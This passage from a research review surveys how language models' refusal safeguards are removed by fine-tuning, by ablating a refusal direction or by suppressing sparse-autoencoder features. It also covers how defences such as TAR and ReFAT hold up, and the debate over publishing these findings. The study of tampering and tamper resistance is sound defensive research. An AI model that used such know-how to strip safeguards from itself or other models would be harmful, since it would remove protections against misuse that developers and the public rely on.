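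For two of the copies, Labunets also tracked the effect throughout training. The refusal rate fell by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16. On 40 questions, that is 22 fewer refusals versus 15, a difference small enough that chance could explain some of it. The copies also started from the finished chat model, so the experiment added new refusals to an existing refusal mechanism rather than building one from scratch.

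All these results come from one model with about 1 billion parameters, small sets of English requests, and a loss computed only on the first token. Each ablation was tested on the same requests used to estimate its direction, which favours the attacker. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once. If varied openings only spread refusal over a handful of directions, an attacker might delete them all, although that could damage the model's other abilities more.

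Stable rank also measures how widely activations spread, not which part of the spread controls refusal. A model could learn 16 ways to begin a refusal while one internal signal still controls whether it refuses. Joad and colleagues found that 11 kinds of refusal share a common core, which makes this a real possibility. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Other methods of refusal training

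The calculations about first words apply most directly to supervised fine-tuning. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to compare this method with two alternatives. In the first, the training examples also included written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The second, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

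For each model, the table shows the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer and the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
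| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Plain supervised fine-tuning did worst overall. It caused the most over-refusal in all three models, and the models still gave many harmful answers. ORPO prevented the most harmful answers, but it used a different training set, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

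The methods also produced different mechanisms. In every model, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked at particular layers and then declined with the first two methods, but grew gradually through the network with reasoning.

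Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components that affected refusal most by replacing their activations on harmful requests with those from harmless ones. In Llama, the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. After fine-tuning with reasoning it came from one MLP layer, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect almost evenly over the components tested, and the rankings for those two versions were unstable when the researchers resampled the requests. How concentrated the effect is therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the training method.

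The paper concludes that none of the methods achieved three desirable properties at once, and it calls this a trilemma. Refusal should be distributed rather than concentrated in a few components. It should be separable from general ability, so that strengthening it does not make the model less capable. It should also be correctable, so that a developer can fix mistakes with small, local edits.

The evidence is too limited to show that the properties are incompatible. The study tested only three methods on three models and left out reinforcement learning on answers that the model generates during training. The researchers also apply their criteria loosely. They say that ORPO fails on separability because it causes over-refusal, yet steering the ORPO version of Gemma left its exam accuracy almost unchanged, at 45% to 47%, which meets their definition of separability.

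Ease of correction and tamper resistance conflict because a part that lets a developer correct refusals with a small edit also lets an adversary disable them with one. If refusal is spread evenly over many components, neither has an obvious place to intervene. The ORPO version of Gemma shows some of this. Steering a single attention head failed to reduce its over-refusal. Steering whole layers away from refusal reduced it only from 31.2% to 20.4%, and barely increased harmful answers. These results are poor for a developer who wants to correct the model but mildly encouraging for tamper resistance, although the researchers did not try to ablate the refusal direction completely.

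## Fine-tuning removes safeguards without locating them

Even refusal that is spread over many components remains exposed to fine-tuning, in which the training algorithm determines what to change. For each weight $w$, it computes the slope of the loss $L$ on the new examples and moves the weight a small step downhill:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the examples show answers to requests that the model would normally refuse. The loss is then high because the model refuses, so the weights that contribute most to refusal tend to have steep slopes, and training changes them the most. Wei and colleagues used the same kind of slope to locate safety-critical weights, but someone who fine-tunes a model never has to look at it.

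### A model with two weights

An invented model with two weights shows how this works, and why even harmless examples can weaken refusal. The model refuses a request with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_{\text{harm}}\,x_{\text{harm}} + w_{\text{all}}\,x_{\text{all}}$$

The input $x_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, while $x_{\text{all}}$ is always 1. Safety training set the harm weight to 3 and the general weight to −2. A harmful request gets $s$ = 3 − 2 = 1, so the model refuses it 73% of the time. A harmless request gets $s$ = −2, so the model refuses it 12% of the time.

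Now someone fine-tunes the model on examples in which it answers. The loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its slope for each weight is $p$ times that weight's input. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, a single harmful example lowers both weights by 0.73, to 2.27 and −2.73. The harmful request then has $s$ = −0.46, and the model refuses it 39% of the time.

A harmless example doesn't change the harm weight, because $x_{\text{harm}}$ is 0. It lowers the general weight by only 0.12, and each further example lowers it by slightly less. After 14 harmless examples and no harmful ones, the general weight is −3.04, and the model refuses the harmful request just under half the time. Its harm weight is still 3, but the lower general weight makes it more likely to answer any request.

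The example shows how harmless data can do this damage and why harmful data would do it faster. But the damage may not be inevitable, because a real model has billions of weights and might learn a new task without becoming more likely to answer in general.

### Harmful and harmless examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues provided early evidence of both effects in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

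| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.

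Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals. It cost less than 20 cents, and OpenAI's checks on training data did not stop it. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples took only five updates to the weights. The developers of both models had put far more work into safety training. The models also answered harmful instructions unlike those in the examples, so they had learned to comply in general rather than to give a few particular answers.

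Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, and the damage varied by category of request. Refusals of requests about fraud and political campaigning, for instance, weakened more consistently than most others. The researchers suspect that the original safety data covered some categories better than others.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the harmless case but don't test them. The model may forget its safety training as the new task overwrites the weights involved, or training it to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. In the two-weight model, the conflict with helpfulness lowered the general weight, whereas forgetting would mean that the harm weight shrank. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signal of harmfulness largely survives fine-tuning, which is evidence against one form of forgetting, in which the model can no longer recognise harm. But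 they fine-tuned on harmful instructions, and a model might still recognise harm after losing the link between recognising it and refusing.

A provider that controls the training can limit the damage by mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples lowered the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the highest harm rating from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 to the Alpaca data lowered it from 31.8% to 22.1%. Neither addition brought the share back to its level before fine-tuning, and anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model can leave the refusal examples out.

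### Freezing the weights that matter most

If researchers can locate the weights that refusal depends on, a natural defence is to freeze them during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this on Llama-2 7B chat. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then answered without a refusal phrase.

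| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing weights helped only when there was very little fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model answered nearly as many harmful requests with two-thirds of its weights frozen as with none frozen. The remaining third still contained over 2 billion weights, evidently enough for fine-tuning to remove the safeguards.

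These figures are much higher than the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found after training the same model on Alpaca, partly because the two groups counted differently. Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase, even useless ones, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harm rating. Training settings may also explain part of the difference, since Qi and colleagues found that less cautious settings did more damage.

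Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds alternative pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism and leave it intact. Something similar happens in the two-weight model. With the harm weight frozen at 3, it takes two harmful examples instead of one before the model is more likely to answer than refuse, because only the general weight can change. The frozen weight still pushes towards refusal, but the general weight outweighs it. Freezing makes no difference to training on harmless examples, because that training never changes the harm weight.

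The freezing results fit this explanation but don't establish it. A useful control would be to freeze an equal number of randomly chosen weights. If that protected the model just as well in the 10-example case, the benefit would come from having fewer weights to train, not from which weights were frozen.

Researchers could also look for the old refusal signal inside the fine-tuned model. If the frozen weights still produced it in response to harmful requests, and later layers overrode it, the model would have a new route around the safeguard. If the signal had disappeared, training would have changed what reaches the frozen weights. To distinguish the two cases, researchers could copy the inputs to the frozen weights from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This should restore refusals if training had cut off the old mechanism, but not if later layers were overriding it.

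### Searching for the worst case

If a model's refusals survive a single fine-tuning run, the defence may have worked, or the tester may have chosen poor training settings. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench partly to distinguish these cases. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its activations while it ran. An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering, for a total of 7,560 trials.

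The worst-case score from each search was the highest harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, among trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original exam accuracy. This score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models and ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. The researchers used weights released by the defences' developers, so a faulty reconstruction cannot explain why these defences failed.

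Harmless data was again less damaging than harmful data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a defence scored 0.35 on average after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but preliminary tests on larger ones gave no sign that size protects them. Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

A high score after tampering does not always mean that tampering removed much. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, but it had already scored 0.64 before, so it was already answering many harmful requests. The score also depends on the quality of the answers. After tampering, chat versions of Llama 3 scored slightly higher than versions without chat training. Both refused at similar rates, so the chat versions apparently scored higher because their answers were more useful. The worst-case score is best understood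 as a measure of how harmful the resulting model could be.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left the average harm score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended models' score. Two others cut the Llama models' exam accuracy from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, and the average harm score still reached at least 0.70.

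Some defences did better against weaker tampering that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this case, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. None of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82 against full-strength fine-tuning. They may therefore help a developer whose data contains a few bad examples, but they would not stop an adversary who chooses all the data.

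### Training against simulated tampering

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), one of the best-known defences, makes tampering part of the model's training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. They then repeatedly fine-tune a temporary copy as an adversary would, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the same tampering would do less damage. In symbols, they look for weights $\theta$ that minimise

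$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is an average over many such attacks. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high when the tampered copy is unsafe. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high when the original model predicts ordinary text badly or when its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two aims.

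TAR approximates how a change to the original would affect the copy after many steps of fine-tuning, because calculating the effect exactly would take too much computation. Suppose a weight is 2 and simulated tampering moves it to 5, where the safety loss has a slope of 0.8. TAR lowers the original weight as if the slope at 2 were also 0.8. This assumes that tampering always adds 3, though it may add more or less when it starts from a different value.

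The choice of safety loss also mattered. When the researchers tried only to raise the adversary's loss, that loss rose for the first few steps of simulated tampering and then quickly fell. For their main application, restricting dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the tampered copy to make uncertain predictions, which eventually worked throughout the simulated run.

On a test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. After fine-tuning by 26 simulated adversaries, the TAR model scored 35.2% on average, while models with four other defences scored between 61.3% and 66.0%. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

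The gain was much smaller for refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR version and 72.5% against the ordinary chat model. Before tampering, the TAR version had a conversation score of 6.3, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

### Claimed and measured durability

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested the knowledge version of TAR and RepNoise, a defence that trains a model's activations for harmful requests to resemble random noise. They repeated the developers' attacks five times each, changing little except the random order of the training examples. The original results fell within the range of these runs, but the worst runs weakened the defences far more. For each of three attacks on TAR, at least one run raised the biology score above 60%, close to that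 of the undefended model. In some RepNoise runs, the model became about as harmful as an undefended one.

An adversary can repeat a failed attempt and keep the best result, so a defence's worst result matters more than its average. TAR's developers had already found that one kind of fine-tuning largely defeated their defence, but only 2 of the 28 adversaries they used at the time were of that kind, so it had little effect on the study's average. If 26 adversaries raised a score to 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average of 32.5% would make the defence look successful, even though an adversary could choose the method that reached 65%.

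Outside testers can also miss the worst case. Che and colleagues' most effective tampering had raised the TAR model's biology score only to 36%. They may have tested a different version of the model, but the gap between 36% and more than 60% shows how much an assessment can depend on who tests the model and how.

Qi and colleagues also found that the underlying information remained in models protected by TAR and RepNoise. Fine-tuning the TAR model on data chosen to exclude the hazardous material largely restored its biology score, and fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to make it answer harmful questions again. This data could not have taught the models the information that the defences were supposed to remove. TAR's resistance seemed to depend heavily on fine-tuning becoming unstable in the first few steps, and the knowledge came back when training stayed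 stable.

TAR also had side effects. The later of two released versions often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also answered more harmful requests outside the area it was meant to protect, with the share rising from 22.2% to 32.2% on one test set and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another. TAR is itself a form of further training, which can erode safeguards, and the researchers suspect that the model forgot some of its refusal training.

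Later evaluations found that TAR gives some protection but greatly lowers exam accuracy. In TamperBench, the published TAR model's worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its exam accuracy before any tampering was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on two other models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that TAR also resisted tampering that involves no training better than an undefended model did on most tests, though not fully.

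The same gap between claims and outside tests exists across the field. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps when other teams test them. Part of this gap comes from comparing examples with steps. A step usually processes several examples, so at 32 per step, 10,000 examples take only 313 steps. But a gap remains even when both sides count steps. Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues defeated it in runs of 1,000. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

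Qi and colleagues suggest learning from how testers certify safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers could likewise specify which kinds of tampering a model withstands and for how long. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release, even though people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards.

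Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make tampering harder. The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of that difficulty, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but it is unclear how much it would hinder an adversary.

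## When does locating a component make it removable?

Someone who fine-tunes a model doesn't need to know where its safeguards are, but does need training examples, and changes a great many weights along the way. An adversary who knew the location might need no training at all and might do less damage to the model. Whether this works depends on four premises:

1. A tool has found a part on which the model's safe behaviour depends.
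2. No other part takes over when that part is gone.
3. The model's useful abilities do not need the part.
4. The adversary can edit the part.

If all four premises are true, the adversary can remove the safe behaviour and keep the abilities. This follows almost by definition, so any disagreement must be about the premises. Most of them can be partly true. For example, other parts of the model may take over some of the component's work, or the abilities may weaken slightly. A false premise rules out only this method, and the model may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning.

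### Locating and controlling

Finding where a model holds some information is different from finding where to change its behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added random noise to the name of its subject, so that the model became less likely to give the right answer. They then restored the original activations at a few layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability $p$ came back:

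$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring some layers raises it to 0.5, the effect is 0.5.

Next, they edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer instead. The edits generally did not work better at layers with a larger effect, so location was a poor guide to editing. At the layer that the editing method normally uses, the correlation between effect size and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the measured location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

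These percentages are a little misleading because edits achieved, on average, over 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for location to explain. But this also means that editing almost any layer would work. Location was also a poor guide for other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a safeguard. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

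Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, where truthfulness was easiest to read. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to fine-tuning that wasn't limited to 16 heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these worked as well on their own, though none of the five had a highly accurate probe.

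Both studies relied mostly on edits that write something new into the model, and neither was about refusal. Such an edit can override a behaviour from many places in the model. Ablation adds nothing new, so if it stops a behaviour without breaking the model, the model was probably relying on the deleted part. The ablations of refusal directions are therefore better evidence for the first premise than a successful edit would be. Researchers who locate a part by ablation have already removed it, at least for the model and requests they tested, whereas locating a part with a probe leaves open whether it can be removed.

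The result may not carry over to other models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats explanations of how safety training changes a model's internals as hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

### When other parts compensate

Other parts of a model can partly make up for a deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport an athlete played. For each layer, they measured how much it directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how far the score fell.

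For most prompts and layers, the replacement lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though it might also have disrupted later layers. When one attention layer was replaced, a later one often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they offset about 70% of the loss.

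Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads. The self-repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

Partial repair saves a refusal only if the refusal's original lead over a compliant answer is larger than the loss that remains after repair. Suppose the refusal leads by 5 points and an adversary deletes a component that contributed 10. Without repair, the refusal would fall 5 points behind. If the model recovers 70% of the loss, the refusal loses only 3 points and still leads by 2. If its original lead had been only 2 points, it would now be 1 point behind.

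The ablations by Arditi and colleagues left less room for repair than those by McGrath and colleagues, who replaced the output of one layer at a time. Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction at every layer, so they would also have deleted it if a later layer had written it again. Only a component that worked through some other direction could have compensated.

In *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such parts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands, each with its own direction. Researchers can change the strength of one feature, convert the sum back into an activation and let the model continue from there.

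The researchers searched for sets of features they could delete to turn refusals into harmful answers. Deleting these sets produced harmful answers to 70% of 861 harmful requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Deleting the same number of random active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

In these sets, 77 of 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Although deleting an inactive feature should change nothing, success fell to 372 requests (43%) in Llama and 103 (12%) in Gemma when the researchers deleted only the active ones. They concluded that deleting the active features turns on inactive ones, which then help sustain the refusal.

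However, the Llama result is hard to interpret. About three-quarters of the dormant features in that model became active on fixed system tokens, almost always the marker that begins every text. The model has not processed any of the request at that point, so a feature that activates there can't be detecting harm, and its activation may just be a side effect of disturbing the model.

The evidence from Gemma is better than the evidence from Llama. Gemma's dormant features activated on a wider range of tokens. Strengthening them during harmless requests made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful or refuse to discuss it. In Llama, the same test produced only stray uses of the word "no". In either case, dormant features give limited protection, because the researchers could delete them along with the active ones.

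Redundancy across the entries of a vector gives no protection against ablation of the whole direction, which deletes all the entries together. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that a vector used to steer refusal kept most of its effect after random deletion of up to about 40% of its entries. This suggests that the signal is spread redundantly over many dimensions, but geometry alone makes the result likely, because a vector that loses a random 40% of its entries typically still has a cosine similarity of about 0.77 (√0.6) with the original.

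So the second premise is not strictly true, but the compensation found so far is too weak to restore most refusals. Developers may be able to train models to have stronger backups. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method meant to give a model several refusal directions, each able to trigger a refusal on its own.

### What removal costs

If refusal shared components with the model's useful abilities, an adversary who removed it would be left with a worse model. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs of such overlap when they tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer. They held one refusal feature at a high strength while the model ran. At the higher of two main strengths, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 58% to 96% on one test set, but refusals of safe requests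 also rose, from 6% to 68%. Exam scores fell steeply, even though the researchers found no case of the model refusing an exam question. They suggested that refusal features may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers had thought.

An adversary, though, wants to weaken refusal features rather than strengthen them. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, weakened them in two models and found much smaller losses. The table compares their suppression results with O'Brien and colleagues' amplification results. For the second exam, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Yeo, Prakash and colleagues used ARC, a set of science questions.

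| Model | Change to refusal features | School mathematics | Second exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 Mini | Amplified | 82.5% → 70.0% | 68.8% → 58.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Amplified more | 82.5% → 35.6% | 68.8% → 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amplified | 78.9% → 60.7% | 68.0% → 59.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Suppressed | 83.7% → 84.2% | 81.7% → 77.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Suppressed | 62.2% → 60.1% | 73.7% → 72.9% |

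The way these interventions work could explain much of the difference. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its strength, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. Changing one feature's strength from $a_k$ to $a_k'$ moves the activation by $(a_k' - a_k)\,d_k$. Yeo and colleagues observed that refusal features are barely active, or not active at all, on harmless requests. On a mathematics question, a refusal feature might have strength 0, so deleting it does nothing. Holding it at 10 adds ten times its direction to the activation. If another part of the model reads a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to this one, its input shifts by 3 on a question that has nothing to do with safety.

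O'Brien and colleagues also found some evidence against a special link between refusal and ability. Amplifying a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy could lower its exam scores even more than amplifying refusal did. They concluded that the losses probably reflect a general limitation of feature steering.

The side effects also depend on which features researchers pick. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models, without choosing them for any connection to refusal. Some had consistent effects and disturbed few other features, while others were much messier. Statistics computed before steering partly predicted which features would be messier, though the most useful statistics differed between models. The choice of features also matters for suppression. When Yeo and colleagues picked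 features only by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless requests, suppressing them cut Gemma's mathematics score by 39 percentage points.

Even well-chosen features affect more than refusal. Llama lost 4 points on the science questions when the researchers ablated the features, but less than 1 point when they ablated its refusal direction. Prakash and colleagues similarly found that deleting features raised prediction loss slightly more than deleting a direction did. Most of the features in their sets seemed to concern programming and punctuation, so the sets may have included some features that the model uses for language in general. Sparse autoencoders are also somewhat unstable. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

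The studies also suggest why removal can take so little effort. Yeo and colleagues found a small core of refusal features, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, that mattered for all seven categories of harm they examined. Suppressing other features, which were specific to some categories, reduced the core's activity by about half in both models, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that features for particular harms feed into a shared stage that produces the refusal. Suppressing the shared stage led to more harmful answers than suppressing the specific features did, so an adversary would not have to alter most of the model's representations of harm.

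On the available evidence, the third premise is close to true for refusal in small models. Ablating directions and pruning low-rank parts of the weights also did little damage in standard tests. But Yeo and colleagues used the same requests to choose their features and to test suppressing them, and two exams can miss a lot of damage.

### Who can make the edit

The fourth premise is true of anyone who has the weights, which includes everyone who downloads an open-weight model but not the users of a hosted model. A hosted model's user could not delete the direction that controls refusal, even if they knew exactly which direction it was.

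Users of a hosted model may still be able to weaken a safeguard through their wording. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. Refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama when the disguise worked, but only 18% and 10% less active when it failed. Unlike an edit to the weights, a disguise affects only one conversation, which the provider can monitor.

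### Should researchers publish these findings?

Researchers who publish the location of a safeguard also reveal it to people who want to remove it, and nobody can withdraw that information later. Ablating a direction requires no training and no examples of harmful answers, so people who could not or would not fine-tune a model may be able to do it. Joad and colleagues report that the discovery of the refusal direction has already led to attacks that ablate it, and they acknowledge that others could misuse techniques like their own. Some teams publish specifics as well as general findings. Prakash and colleagues, for example, released their code and the identities of the features they found.

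The risk may also grow as interpretability improves. Hase and colleagues found that locating facts helped little in editing them, but they thought interpretability would probably help eventually. They warn that if it does, it could also help people insert harmful beliefs or dangerous knowledge into models.

Defenders of publication reply that removal was already inexpensive. Qi and colleagues showed this with fine-tuning in 2023, before the work on refusal directions appeared. O'Brien and colleagues argue that misusing feature steering requires access to the weights, and that anyone with that access could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

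Secrecy would also hurt defenders. In ordinary tests, a model whose refusals depend on one direction can look the same as one whose refusals depend on many. Developers need to know the difference before they release the weights, because they can't repair the model afterwards. Some defences use the attack itself. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* repeatedly finds a direction whose ablation disables refusal, then trains the model to refuse without it. The same research can improve monitoring. Yeo and colleagues found that a classifier trained on refusal features alone was better than one trained on full activations at telling plainly harmful requests from disguised ones that the model had answered. Its average accuracy was 0.86 against 0.68 in Gemma, and 0.75 against 0.51 in Llama.

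None of these teams estimated how much publication had helped attackers or defenders, so their claims rest on argument. The point about fine-tuning is convincing for ordinary open-weight models, because an adversary who can already fine-tune cheaply gains little from a second method. It would be less convincing for a model that resisted fine-tuning, because a published location might then offer the easiest way to disable its safeguards.

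Yeo and colleagues also defend their work on the grounds that earlier papers had documented similar weaknesses. That is reasonable for a single paper, but each new paper can cite the previous one, and the defense leaves out their combined effect. The case for publishing is strongest for general findings that developers of any model can use, such as the finding that refusal depends on a few directions. It is weaker for a list of features in a particular model, which makes the work easier to check but also means an adversary doesn't have to search for those features.

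## Making refusal harder to find or remove

To ablate a refusal direction, an attacker estimates the direction, usually as a difference in means, and then deletes it. A developer can try to defeat either step by modifying a finished chat model. Some defences train the model to keep refusing after the deletion, while others corrupt the estimate so that the attacker deletes a different direction.

The developer has to apply these defences before releasing the model. They cannot protect a model that people have already downloaded because, as Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, an attacker who has the original weights can ablate those instead. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for erasing the refusal direction from a model's weights.)

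### Training refusal to survive ablation

The most direct defence is to ablate the direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, called their version ReFAT. They fine-tuned three chat models to refuse 5,000 harmful requests and answer 5,000 harmless ones, removing the difference in means from the activations for a share $p$ of the harmful requests. In symbols, the loss is

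$$L = p\,L_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{ablated}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{intact}} + L_{\text{help}}$$

A model that relied only on this direction to refuse would do badly on the first term, so training pushes it to develop other mechanisms for refusing. The direction changes as the weights change, so the researchers recomputed it every four training steps.

The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer after its refusal direction was removed. The middle column is for ordinary refusal training on the same data, without ablation.

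| Model | Undefended | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

In Llama, nearly all the benefit came from ablating during training, while in Gemma more than half came from the extra refusal examples. None of the models lost more than 0.7 points on a broad exam. In published examples, the defended Llama model refused even after opening with a friendly phrase that sounded like the start of an answer, so its refusals evidently no longer depended entirely on the first few words.

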